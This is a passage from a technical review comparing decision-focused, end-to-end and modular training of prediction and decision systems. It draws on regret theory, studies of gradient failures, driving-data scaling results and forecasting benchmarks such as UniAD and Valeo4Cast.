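Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, turned this trade-off into a general theory. They let the size of the model's error shrink as n^−α while the data grow. This is a mathematical device for comparing the error with the sampling noise, which shrinks as n^−½, and it doesn't mean that the world changes with the size of the dataset. When the two are of similar size, the average regret times n approaches, for a single decision,

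½ × V × (variance + b²)

where V is the curvature of the expected cost and b is the scaled bias that the wrong model causes. The variance is lowest for estimate-then-optimise and highest for sample average approximation, and the bias has the opposite order.

| Model error compared with sampling noise | Lowest bias | Lowest variance | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | All negligible | Estimate-then-optimise | Estimate-then-optimise |
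| Similar | Sample average approximation | Estimate-then-optimise | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | Sample average approximation | All negligible | Sample average approximation |

Wherever the methods differ in bias or variance, the integrated method falls between the others. It can still have the lowest regret in the middle row, because moderate bias and moderate variance together may add up to less than a large amount of either.

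The direction of the model's error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues give the bias as

b = E[u(z) × (IF(z) − IF_SAA(z))]

Here u(z) describes where the true distribution puts more or less weight than the model, and IF(z) is how strongly a single observation z influences the decision under a given method (IF_SAA is this quantity for sample average approximation). For the baker, the IF values are the shifts per day given earlier, multiplied by n. The model's error does harm only to the extent that it changes the frequency of days whose influence differs between the methods.

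Some modelling errors are nearly harmless. In one example from Lan and colleagues, the model is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, while the true distribution is a slightly tilted bell curve that is never exactly normal. A small tilt acts almost like a shift of the mean, which the model can match by adjusting its own mean, so even estimate-then-optimise has negligible bias compared with the sampling noise.

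Lan and colleagues also ran simulations with several products, in which unsold stock cost 5 per unit and missed sales cost 1. Their model assumed that demand for product j was normal with mean jθ, where θ was the only parameter. One parameter can't produce every combination of orders, so here the integrated method differed from sample average approximation. They set α to 2, 0.5 and 0.1, which for 100 observations means model errors of about 0.0001, 0.1 and 0.63. Estimate-then-optimise had the lowest regret at the smallest error, and sample average approximation had the lowest at the largest. The integrated method did best at the middle error in both directions of error they tried, but they tried only two, and the theory doesn't guarantee that result.

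Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, approached the same gap with bounds for finite samples. They broke the regret into terms that shrink at different speeds:

estimate-then-optimise: R ≈ κ_E + A/√n + B_E/n

integrated method: R ≈ κ_I + B_I/n

The constants κ_E and κ_I are the regrets that remain with unlimited data, and κ_I is never larger than κ_E. The term A is random with an average of zero. The integrated method has no such term because it finds the parameters that give the model its lowest cost, and small errors around those parameters hardly change the cost. Elmachtoub and colleagues call the lower constant and the absence of A a "universal double benefit".

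The baker with uniform demand shows both parts of the benefit. At an order of 2.30, every extra loaf is wasted, so sampling error in the order directly changes the cost. With 100 days of data, the regret of the likelihood fit is about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13, while the average regret of the cost-based fit is about 0.009. The second part of the benefit is limited because A averages zero, so it makes the regret less predictable without raising its average.

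Estimate-then-optimise can have the advantage only in the last term, B/n. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that, when the model is nearly correct and some further conditions hold, estimate-then-optimise is less likely than the integrated method to produce very large regrets, up to a statistical error that vanishes as the data grow. Neither method is always better at more moderate levels of regret. Someone who mainly fears rare, large mistakes might therefore prefer estimate-then-optimise even if the model is slightly wrong.

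### Scarce and noisy training data

The theory suggests that decision-focused learning should struggle when data are scarce, because it learns less from each example. In the two-route problem, observations with x above 4 improve the forecast of the cost but do little to help the driver decide when to switch. Liu recommends collecting data near the switching point instead, between x = 0 and x = 2. A dataset gathered for forecasting may contain few such examples.

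When the predictor supplies the costs of all routes, the decision loss also can't determine their scale, because doubling every predicted cost leaves the cheapest route unchanged. In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared three decision-focused methods with an ordinary forecaster on a shortest-path problem. The ordinary forecaster's predictions had a distribution similar to that of the true costs, while the decision-focused predictions deviated from it considerably.

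Their remedy is to train an ordinary predictor first, freeze it, and multiply each of its outputs by a correction factor. A small network learns the factors from the decision loss, but each factor must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0 the system is purely modular, and a larger ε gives the decision more influence. The frozen predictor can be a decision tree or a simulator that doesn't pass gradients. Yang and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error of d predictions ĉ can rise by at most

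ε × ‖ĉ‖ / √d

If every prediction is 10 and ε is 0.1, for example, the error can rise by at most 1. They report better decisions than with the original predictors, on synthetic problems and on two subsidy problems from ride-hailing. The guarantee covers only prediction accuracy. It doesn't ensure that the corrected decisions are better on new data, and with few examples the correction network can overfit within its limits.

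In *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that training on the decision loss raises the risk of overfitting to noisy data. They worked on discounts at Meituan, a Chinese platform for deliveries and bookings. The same customer may react differently to a hotel discount depending on whether an employer is paying, and the data don't record who pays. Their method groups similar customers and chooses a discount for each group from its average revenue and cost, with a penalty for groups whose results vary a lot. The network that finds the groups is trained only on prediction losses.

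In a live test, their method raised the number of orders by 0.53% and the value of sales by 0.65% compared with the platform's existing algorithm. The company was testing its own method, and the gain could come from the grouping, the penalty or both. The test shows that a modular system can beat an algorithm in commercial use, but not that the decision gradient would have made the system worse. Also, the noise was in the training records, whereas upstream noise reaches the decision module while the system is running.

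### Faults after training

All the theorems above assume that the predictor works the same way after training and that its data come from the same distribution. They cover errors from sampling noise and wrong models, but not faults that corrupt the predictor's output after training, such as a cracked lens or a software bug. The methods may rank differently under such faults.

If a fault multiplies the fitted m by 0.8 or 1.2 before it reaches the optimiser in the baker example with uniform demand, the expected costs with unlimited training data are as follows.

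| Fit | No fault | m 20% too low | m 20% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| By likelihood | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.76 |
| By cost | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

The likelihood fit does better when the fault lowers m, because the fault happens to cancel the model's error, but the cost-based fit keeps its lead when the fault raises m. If demand were exponential, both fits would approach the same m, and the fault would harm both equally. These results can't be predicted from how well either method did before the fault.

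One of Liu's results applies to prediction errors of any origin. If the cost is linear in the predicted quantities, as in route planning, the loss from acting on a wrong prediction is at most the size of the prediction error times the largest distance between two possible decisions. A small fault in an accurate predictor therefore can't cause a large loss. A predictor trained only on decisions has no such protection if its outputs were never close to the true costs, even if they led to perfect decisions during training.

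The exact decision loss also ignores how close a prediction is to changing the decision. Suppose the variable route really costs 1.5 and the fixed route costs 1. Predictions of 1.01 and 1.5 for the variable route both send the driver along the fixed route, so both have zero loss. If a fault then lowers each prediction by 0.1, a driver using the first switches to the variable route, which costs 0.5 more, while a driver using the second stays on the fixed route. An ordinary forecasting loss would pull the prediction towards 1.5. Many decision-focused methods train on smooth substitutes for the exact loss, and some of those may reward a safety margin.

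The theory also doesn't cover downstream modules that learn. It assumes an optimiser that is given the true loss of every action and makes the best use of any prediction it receives, whereas a learned planner has to learn from examples how to respond to the predictor's output.

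## Weak gradients and the data that joint training needs

A learned planner starts with random weights, and so does a detector trained from scratch. If the decision loss is the only loss (λ = 0), every correction to the detector passes through a planner whose responses are still nearly arbitrary. The gradient is zero where the braking response is flat, but a nonzero gradient can also be useless if it points in a different direction for every example, so that the corrections mostly cancel.

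A detector that learns little from such a signal leaves more errors for the planner to compensate for. Suppose a detector trained on labels misses 2% of obstacles, and the planner still brakes for half of those, perhaps because they were visible a moment earlier. The car then fails to brake for 1% of obstacles. If the detector missed 10%, the planner would have to brake for 90% of the missed obstacles to match that rate.

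### Lines in three images

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, produced this problem with a simple task. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and contains one straight line, which slopes up (label +1) or down (label −1). The input is a set of k images, and the correct answer is the product of their labels, so it is +1 when the number of downward lines is even. An image network gives each image a score, and a parity network computes the answer from the k scores. Each network can easily learn its part when trained separately.

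The end-to-end version was trained only on a loss for the final answer. The other version, which added a loss for the slope of each line, learned the task within 2,500 training steps for every number of images tested. The end-to-end version learned it with one or two images, but with three it failed completely, even after 20,000 steps.

A simplified calculation shows why a third image makes such a difference. Suppose the parity network already works and multiplies the scores, each of which is +1 or −1, while the untrained image network gets the slope right 55% of the time. Write y for a true label, s for a score and t for the correct answer. If the loss is −t × s₁ × s₂ × s₃, the correction to the score of image 1 is

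t × s₂ × s₃ = y₁ × (y₂s₂) × (y₃s₃)

This has the right sign, that of y₁, when the other two scores are both right or both wrong, which happens in 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of cases. The figure is 55% with two images and 50.05% with four. It takes on the order of 10,000 tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.5% of the time, and about a million if it lands heads 50.05% of the time. A slope label gives the right sign every time, however many images there are.

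Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured this effect as a signal-to-noise ratio. If h is the correct answer and g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, each example pushes the weights along h × g. The signal is the squared length of the average push, and the noise is how much single pushes scatter around it:

signal = ‖E[h g]‖²

noise = E‖h g − E[h g]‖²

In the simplified calculation, the ratio is about 1/100 for two images and 1/10,000 for three. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also estimated the ratio for the last layer of the real image network at the start of training. With three or more images, the ratio was so small that sampling noise and rounding errors could hide the signal. They also proved, for an idealised version of the task, that the gradient's information about the correct slope rule shrinks exponentially with k, whatever the network's architecture.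 An earlier study had attributed a similar failure to local minima, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that uninformative gradients caused it.

Parity is close to the worst case for this kind of training, because changing any one label reverses the answer. An obstacle detector is easier to train, because a higher obstacle score should almost never make the car brake less, so the corrections tend to point the same way. The ball that rolls into the road is more like parity, because the right response depends on the type of road. Until the system can tell a residential street from a motorway, the corrections to the ball detector partly cancel.

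The version that succeeded minimised both losses, so it was joint training with λ above zero. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against dropping the upstream labels, but little evidence against letting the decision gradient cross the interface.

### Modules that disrupt each other's training

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) reports similar failures in a task without parity. Each module has 94 weights and only has to copy one of ten symbols from input to output through a layer of four units. A chain of modules has the same task, whatever its length, but the training effort rose about tenfold with each added module, up to four modules. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

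Glasmachers then attached the copying modules to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network was right about 99.3% of the time alone and nearly 99% with one copying module. With two, only three runs in ten learned to recognise every digit, and with four, no run learned anything. Starting from well-trained image filters did not help, although training with four modules left those filters intact. He explains that the gradient at each weight depends on all the modules after it, so the gradient gives no useful direction until some of those modules work.

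Some of this may be due to the modules' design. Their narrow layers use sigmoid units, whose slope is at most a quarter, so the gradient tends to shrink at each of these layers. Many newer networks have shortcut connections that carry the gradient around such layers. Glasmachers calls his examples somewhat contrived.

In his other experiment, a simulated robot plans five moves on a small grid taken from the board game RoboRally. A world model predicts the result and reward of each move, and an action selector learns to choose moves with a high predicted reward. When both learned at the same time, only 47 of 100 runs succeeded. In the rest, the robot only turned, which avoids penalties but never reaches the goal. Training worked reliably when the world model was trained first, on random moves, and the selector afterward.

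A stop-gradient would not have prevented those failures, because the world model already received no gradient from the planning loss and learned only from the observed results of moves. The modules interfered through the data. A poor selector never visited the parts of the grid that the world model needed to learn, and the world model's errors then made the selector worse.

### Labels for intermediate steps

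*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that intermediate labels can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. Its main example is again parity. The input is a string of d zeros and ones, and the answer is whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. In the labelled version, the training examples also contain the parity of each pair of relevant positions, then of each group of four, and so on up to the answer. A string of 32 digits, with 16 relevant positions, takes 15 steps, each of which depends on only two earlier values.

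With these labels, a simple recurrent network learns the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with d, whereas gradient descent needs exponentially many without them. The negative result covers only full gradient descent, which averages over all the data before each update. Gradient descent that updates on small samples can learn parity efficiently from a specially constructed starting point. In practice, though, a Transformer the size of the language model BERT-base learned strings of length 32 easily with the labels, but still failed without them after more than two million steps.

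During training, the network sees the correct results of all earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on its own results. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate in use is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, each measured on correct inputs. If each of the 15 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. Errors still accumulate in the labelled system, but it does better than a system without labels, which learns nothing. Wies and colleagues leave open which practical tasks need such labels.

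### Testing for rare failures

Engineers need data not only to train a system but also to show that it is safe. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue that modular systems need far less data for this. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They point out that telling a failure rate of ε from one of 2ε takes on the order of 1/ε test cases, because a much smaller test would probably contain no failures. For a system that may fail once in a million cases, this means millions of test cases.

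Suppose a car has a camera detector and a radar detector, and it misses an obstacle only if both fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. In 10,000 cases, each detector should fail about ten times, which is enough for a rough estimate of its failure rate. Observing ten joint failures would take about ten million cases.

Exact independence is unlikely, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume only that when one detector fails, the other is at most c times as likely to fail as usual. In their example, three components each fail about once in a million cases and c is 1.1, so all three fail together in about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of cases.

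The result depends heavily on c. If a tenth of each detector's failures are shared, for example because heavy spray affects both sensors, the joint failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate under independence, so c is 100, and testing the detectors separately would not reveal it. To rule out this much overlap with 95% confidence, engineers would need to see about 30 camera failures, all with the radar working, which takes about 30,000 cases. Ruling out a 1% overlap takes about 300,000 cases, and showing that the detectors are close to independent takes about three million. Separate testing therefore saves data only if engineers have other grounds for assuming that c is small, such as the different physics of cameras and radar.

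Engineers could test two detectors separately in a jointly trained car as long as the outputs remained readable, so the argument also doesn't require modular training. But joint training might weaken the backup, because once the camera alone is enough for the right decision, the decision loss gives the radar detector little gradient, even if that detector is still poor. A separate upstream loss for each detector would keep both improving.

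### Extra losses and pretrained models

Many current systems avoid the conditions under which the 2017 experiments failed. UniAD, for example, trains tracking and mapping before it adds the other tasks. Other systems start from large models already trained to interpret images, although the decision gradient can damage what those models have learned.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) used both pretrained models and an extra loss in *DriveVLA-W0*. They describe a "supervision deficit" in driving models with billions of weights that learn only from the points on the driver's path, which are just a few numbers per example. To address this, they also trained the model to predict camera images, which needs no annotators because the recorded video supplies the correct images. They built versions on two pretrained models, Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and trained each with and without the image loss on up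 to 70 million frames. The table shows how the image loss changed the results.

| Pretrained model | Measure | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | Path error | 3.6% lower | 3.6% higher | 28.8% lower |
| Emu3 | Collision rate | 2.7% lower | 8.0% lower | 19.7% lower |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Path error | 19.9% lower | 5.4% lower | 3.7% lower |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Collision rate | 12.2% lower | 11.0% higher | 15.9% lower |

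Li and colleagues conclude that the image loss increases the benefit of more data. The Emu3 results mostly fit that claim, but with Qwen2.5-VL the image loss reduced path error by less as the data grew. The test set had only 100 scenarios, so some of this inconsistency may be due to chance. At the largest scale, the image loss helped on all four measures, which suggests that even 70 million frames do not fully make up for a weak training signal.

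Pretraining can also hurt performance when the training signal is weak. After pretraining on one driving dataset, the Emu3 version without the image loss did worse on a second dataset with different manoeuvres, while the version with the image loss improved.

### Returns to more driving data

If weak gradients only slow learning, enough data might compensate. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) measured how much a system trained without upstream labels improves with more data. They trained a network to predict the car's path over the next three seconds from a camera image, the car's motion and a navigation command. Their datasets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving.

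Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error at the end of the path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6%. By the paper's extrapolation, reducing the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. On the fitted curve, even unlimited data would lower the error by only about 7%.

Model size explains part of this. Naumann and colleagues reached the same error with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192 when they used an image network about twice as large. They did not train a version with upstream labels, so we can't tell from their results how much of the remaining slowdown comes from weak gradients.

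In simulated driving, more training data stopped helping much sooner. On motorways with little traffic, the average distance between failures levelled off at around one kilometre with 256 hours of data. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors that take the car into positions absent from the recordings of human drivers. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a 2025 technical report, describes a more favourable trend, with failures in simulated driving falling as a power law as pretraining compute grew. Its models were motion forecasters adapted to drive, so the two results may differ because of the task as well as the scale.

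The benefit of more data also depends on the form of the planner. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compares planners that output a single path, as Naumann and colleagues' network does, with diffusion planners, which can represent several possible paths. The single-path planner was slightly better with little data, but the diffusion planner kept improving up to the largest dataset, where it was well ahead. A plateau can therefore come from the downstream module even if the upstream module could still learn more.

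### Rare situations

Most recorded driving is uneventful. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8% of the examples were lane keeping, 5.2% were turns and 3% were lane changes. A model trained on all 8,192 hours had an error of 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. Dangerous situations are much rarer. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset, contains about 12 hours of situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03% in daily driving. If they took up 0.03% of driving time, 8,192 hours would include about two and a half hours of them.

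Selecting training data carefully can help more than adding more data. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided driving data into domains, estimated how quickly each improved the driving score, and kept adding data from the most useful ones. Their method outperformed other data selection methods while using up to 80% less data.

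Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied what driving policies learn from ordinary traffic. They trained one policy to imitate human drivers and another by reinforcement learning, then used simple classifiers, called probes, to read predictions of other vehicles' positions from the policies' internal numbers. With more data, the policies became better at ignoring distant vehicles. But before a collision, the imitation policy's internal signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely for a firm conclusion.

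Jeon and colleagues also changed the internal prediction for another vehicle, and the policy's own plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the other. Replacing a wrong prediction with the right one often improved the plan, so the planning part could apparently often use a better forecast than the one it received. However, they had only 21 such cases across the two policies, and they read the plans with probes instead of letting the car drive. These policies also received the positions of other vehicles directly, so a camera-based system would have to cope with detection errors as well as the late forecasts.

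## Training the decision module on imperfect inputs

Training on predicted inputs lets a planner learn to tolerate its detector's errors without any gradient across the interface.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

A simple version of this idea adds random noise to correct inputs. Suppose the correct description is z, the right action is t, and the loss is the squared error (g(z) − t)². If z receives a small random error with mean zero and variance v in each component, the average loss becomes approximately

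(g(z) − t)² + v × ‖J‖² + v × (g(z) − t) × C

J is the Jacobian of g, which lists how much the action changes per unit of change in each input. C is the sum of g's second derivatives, which measures how sharply the response curves. The formula includes v because positive and negative errors cancel on average, but their squares do not.

The last term vanishes once the policy gives the right action on the training examples, as Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis point out in their version of this derivation in *Staying on the Manifold* (2025). This leaves v × ‖J‖², which penalises policies that react strongly to small changes in their input. According to *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011), Bishop proved in 1995 that adding noise and penalising the Jacobian are essentially equivalent under some assumptions.

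A real detector's errors are rarely the same size in every direction. A single camera usually locates an obstacle more accurately from side to side than in depth. If the depth error has variance 1 and the sideways error has variance 0.01, the penalty is 1 × J_depth² + 0.01 × J_side², so the planner can remain sensitive to sideways position. Equal noise in both directions would needlessly weaken its response to sideways position. Jacobsen and colleagues prove a similar result for data on a curved surface, where noise along the surface penalises only the sensitivity along it. In their tests, such noise improved generalisation on strongly curved surfaces. Training on a detector's real outputs gives each direction about the right weight without anyone measuring the errors.

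### How far to rely on an estimate

Suppose a car drifts to either side of its lane, and the right steering correction equals its distance s from the lane centre. Over many moments, s has mean 0 and variance 1. The upstream module reports z = s + e, where e is independent noise with variance v = 0.25, and the policy steers by a = k × z. Its average squared error is

(1 − k)² + k² × v

The first term is the error on correct inputs, and the second is the sensitivity penalty, which is exact here because the response is a straight line. Training on correct states gives k = 1 and an error of 0.25. Training on the estimates gives k = 1/(1 + v) = 0.8, which lowers the error to 0.20. The table shows how both policies perform if the noise changes after training.

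| Noise variance in use | Error when trained on correct states (k = 1) | Error when trained on estimates (k = 0.8) | Error with the best k for that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Training on estimates therefore helps even when the noise is four times as strong as in training, although a policy retrained for that noise would do better still. It can hurt when the upstream module improves, because the policy keeps shrinking estimates that are now accurate. Below a noise variance of about 0.11, the policy trained on correct states performs better.

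If the state and the noise are normally distributed, no policy that receives only this one estimate can have an error below 0.20. Joint training could reduce the error further, but only by changing the estimate. Roughly, training on predicted inputs makes the best use of the information in z, while gradient coupling can change what information z contains.

Systematic errors are easier to correct than random ones. Suppose the lane estimate is always exactly 0.5 too high because someone mounted the camera at a slight angle. A planner trained on real estimates can learn to subtract 0.5, which removes the error. The policies with k = 1 and k = 0.8 have errors of 0.25 and 0.20, so training with random noise helps little here. But if a mechanic straightens the camera, this planner still subtracts 0.5, and its error rises from 0 to 0.25.

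### A ticket-booking system with simulated errors

Policies that act over several steps can do more than discount a doubtful input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, trained a policy to book cinema tickets in conversation with a simulated user whose goal the system has to find out. A conversation succeeds if the system books a ticket that meets all the user's constraints. The policy is a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. Handwritten rules supplied its first training examples, and it then improved by trial and error.

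An error simulator altered the user's intents and slots before they reached the policy. It could replace an intent with a similar one (a request for the theatre became a request for the film title) or with one of a different type (a request for the title became a statement of it). It could also delete a slot, change only its value, or change both the slot and its value. The table shows the success rates when intents and slots had the same error rate.

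| Error rate | Learned policy | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 41% |
| 10% | 79% | 21% |
| 20% | 76% | 12% |

The learned policy lost 14 points between the lowest and highest error rates, and the rules lost 29. But the policy was 49 points ahead without any errors, so most of its 64-point lead at the highest rate did not come from handling errors better. Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each error rate. They did not test a policy trained without errors at a 20% error rate, so their results don't show how much training on errors contributed.

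*Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports the same experiment, with 91% instead of 90% in the first row, and compares the kinds of error. More intent errors made the policy only slightly worse, while more slot errors clearly reduced success. Wrong slot values did the most damage. The system can ask about a deleted slot, but a wrong start time of 7 pm looks as plausible as the 9 pm the user wanted.

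The policy learned to double-check details with the user, which made conversations slightly longer. If a fifth of the values are wrong and the errors are independent, the first and second answers are both wrong only 4% of the time. Double-checking probably helps less in practice than with random simulated errors, because a real speech recogniser that mishears an unusual film title may well mishear it again.

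The first paper has "end-to-end" in its title, but its interface consisted of symbols throughout. In the error-rate experiments, a simulator generated the errors, so there was no language module for a gradient to reach. Li and colleagues also trained a policy with a working language module. It took longer to learn but still outperformed the rule-based policy. These results show that a policy can adapt to noise. The joint model by Yang and colleagues also sent the action error back into the network that read the words.

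Li and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Lemon and Liu, in which policies trained with a lot of noise transferred better to new conditions than policies trained with little. The steering example has the same asymmetry. A policy trained with noise of variance 1 has an error 0.25 above the minimum if the noise disappears, while a policy trained without noise has an error 0.50 above the minimum if noise of that variance appears.

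### Forecasters with the same detections

Xu and colleagues, whose map test is described in the opening section, also compared conventional forecasters with jointly trained ones when both received the same real detections. They used nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. They took the detections and tracks from two jointly trained systems, UniAD and ViP3D, and passed them to LaPred, a forecaster trained separately on correct tracks. Each model could make six forecasts per vehicle.

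| Source of detections | Forecaster | Forecasting precision (mAPf) | Average distance error | Final distance error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | UniAD | 0.117 | 1.84 m | 3.26 m | 22.8% |
| UniAD | LaPred | 0.143 | 2.50 m | 4.21 m | 23.7% |
| ViP3D | ViP3D | 0.034 | 3.54 m | 5.94 m | 43.2% |
| ViP3D | LaPred | 0.113 | 2.37 m | 3.90 m | 22.4% |

LaPred clearly outperformed ViP3D on every measure. It had higher precision than UniAD but larger distance errors. AgentFormer, another conventional forecaster, also had higher precision than ViP3D, but its precision was lower than UniAD's (0.069 against 0.094 when each made five forecasts).

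The precision measure comes from *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022). In the version that Xu and colleagues used, a prediction is correct only if the detected vehicle is within 2 metres of a real one at the start and the best forecast ends within 4 metres of that vehicle's final position. Missed vehicles and false detections lower the score. But the distance errors cover only detections that match a real vehicle, so a system can reduce them by leaving out difficult cases. Peri and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that reported only cars it predicted would stay still. The model could not forecast moving cars, yet its average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 1.13 metres for the forecasting model Trajectron++.

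LaPred and UniAD worked from the same detections, so a different choice of vehicles is unlikely to explain their whole disagreement. They had almost the same miss rate, the share of matched vehicles whose best forecast ends more than 4 metres off, but UniAD's errors were smaller on average. A forecast that ends 30 metres off raises the average error much more than one that ends 5 metres off, but both count the same for precision.

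UniAD's lower precision is still unexplained. Precision also depends on confidence, because the measure ranks all predictions from most to least confident. A system that reports one real car and one phantom scores 1 if the real car ranks first and 0.5 if the phantom does. UniAD may have ranked its predictions less well, but Xu and colleagues do not separate this effect from the others.

LaPred may also have had an unfair advantage over UniAD. It normally uses a correct road map and appears to have done so in the main comparison, while UniAD had to infer its map from camera images. In a separate test with correct vehicle tracks, LaPred scored 0.760 with the correct map and 0.499 with a predicted one, even after further training on predicted maps. If its score of 0.143 in the main comparison fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.094, below UniAD's 0.117. ViP3D also used a correct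 map, so LaPred's win over it is harder to attribute to the map.

In the map test, ViP3D made as little use of its map as UniAD did. It scored 0.034 with its map and 0.033 with an empty one, and further training without any map raised its score to 0.040. AgentFormer's score, however, fell from 0.388 to 0.057 when Xu and colleagues removed the map, and recovered only to 0.289 after further training without it.

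Peri and colleagues had earlier found that joint training performed better. Their jointly trained model, FutureDet, scored 33.5 on their 100-point version of the precision measure, while a pipeline of a detector, a tracker and Trajectron++ scored 23.4. They suggest that errors may have compounded in the pipeline. But another modular pipeline, which used the same detector and had no learned forecaster, scored 31.2 by assuming that each car would keep its current velocity. Most of the deficit therefore seems to come from how poorly Trajectron++ handled imperfect tracks, rather than from the lack of a gradient between the modules.

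### A small gain and a large one from fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues found that training the forecaster LaPred on imperfect tracks improved it only slightly. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained model, raised its precision from 0.180 to 0.198 with UniAD's detections and from 0.317 to 0.339 with those of VoxelNext, a detector that uses lidar (laser range measurements). Training on correct positions with random shifts added changed precision by between −0.007 and +0.009. LaPred's precision was 0.760 with correct tracks, so Xu and colleagues concluded that simple fine-tuning does not close the gap.

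Precision somewhat understates the benefit of fine-tuning. With UniAD's detections, fine-tuning reduced LaPred's final distance error by 23%, from 3.42 to 2.64 metres. Much of the gap in precision would also remain with any forecaster, because a forecaster can't predict the path of a vehicle that is absent from its input, just as no steering policy could get below 0.20 with the noisy lane estimate. Xu and colleagues' error counts imply that UniAD missed about 69% of the annotated vehicle positions, and VoxelNext about 51%.

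Fine-tuning sometimes worked well where the information was still present. AgentFormer's precision dropped from 0.388 to 0.034, lower than with no map, when it received maps from an upstream model called SimpleBEV. Fine-tuning on those maps raised it to 0.361, recovering more than 90% of the loss. This shows that much of the loss came from AgentFormer's unfamiliarity with predicted maps rather than from the maps' quality. Xu and colleagues still regard predicted maps as an inadequate replacement for correct ones, and LaPred's results with another map model support this view.

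A few months later, a team that included several of the same researchers obtained a much larger gain (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2024, *Valeo4Cast*). They entered a modular system in a forecasting competition on Argoverse 2, a dataset with 26 types of object. The system combined a lidar detector, a tracker without trainable parts, and MTR, a forecaster with 60 million weights. They first trained MTR on correct tracks. Then they ran the detector and tracker on the training data, matched each resulting track to the nearest annotated one, and trained MTR to predict the object's annotated future path from its imperfect past track.

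They kept low-confidence detections, so several predicted tracks could match the same real object. The forecaster therefore trained on multiple flawed versions of that object's past trajectory, all paired with the same correct future trajectory. This resembles adding noise to the inputs, except that the errors come from the detector.

The team also removed one component at a time and measured the results on the validation set.

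| Version | Forecasting precision (mAPf, %) | Final distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.0 | 0.96 m |
| Without fine-tuning on predicted inputs | 43.3 | 3.24 m |
| Without special treatment of stationary objects | 54.6 | 0.94 m |
| Without pretraining on over 1,300 hours of other tracks | 62.9 | 0.98 m |

Fine-tuning on predicted inputs added 19.7 points, far more than any other component, while pretraining made almost no difference. Precision doubled from 33.6 to 67.5 for objects that did not move in a straight line at constant speed.

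On the test set, the modular system scored 63.8, 13.3 points more than the runner-up, Le3DE2E, which was trained end to end. Better perception can't explain the lead, because Le3DE2E scored higher on both detection and tracking. The special treatment of stationary objects could account for some of it, since it added 8.4 points on the validation set. But without fine-tuning on predicted inputs, the modular system's validation score was about seven points below Le3DE2E's test score. Comparing scores from different sets is rough, but the modular system probably wouldn't have won without the fine-tuning.

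### Why the two results differ

The two studies used different forecasters, datasets and scoring rules, so their gains are not directly comparable. The nuScenes score covered only moving cars, trucks and buses, while the Argoverse 2 score covered many more types of object and averaged over different types of motion, including standing still. Valeo4Cast notes that fine-tuning taught MTR new types of trajectory as well as tolerance of errors. Some of the 19.7 points therefore reflect better coverage of the task, and fine-tuning on correct tracks of the same objects would also have produced them, but nobody has measured how many.

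Another possible reason for the small gains on nuScenes, given by Xu and colleagues, is that an upstream module makes fewer errors on the data it was trained on. MapTR, the model that supplied LaPred's predicted maps, had a precision of 94.7 on its training scenes but 62.8 on new ones. A forecaster that learns from the outputs on the training scenes is therefore trained on too few errors.

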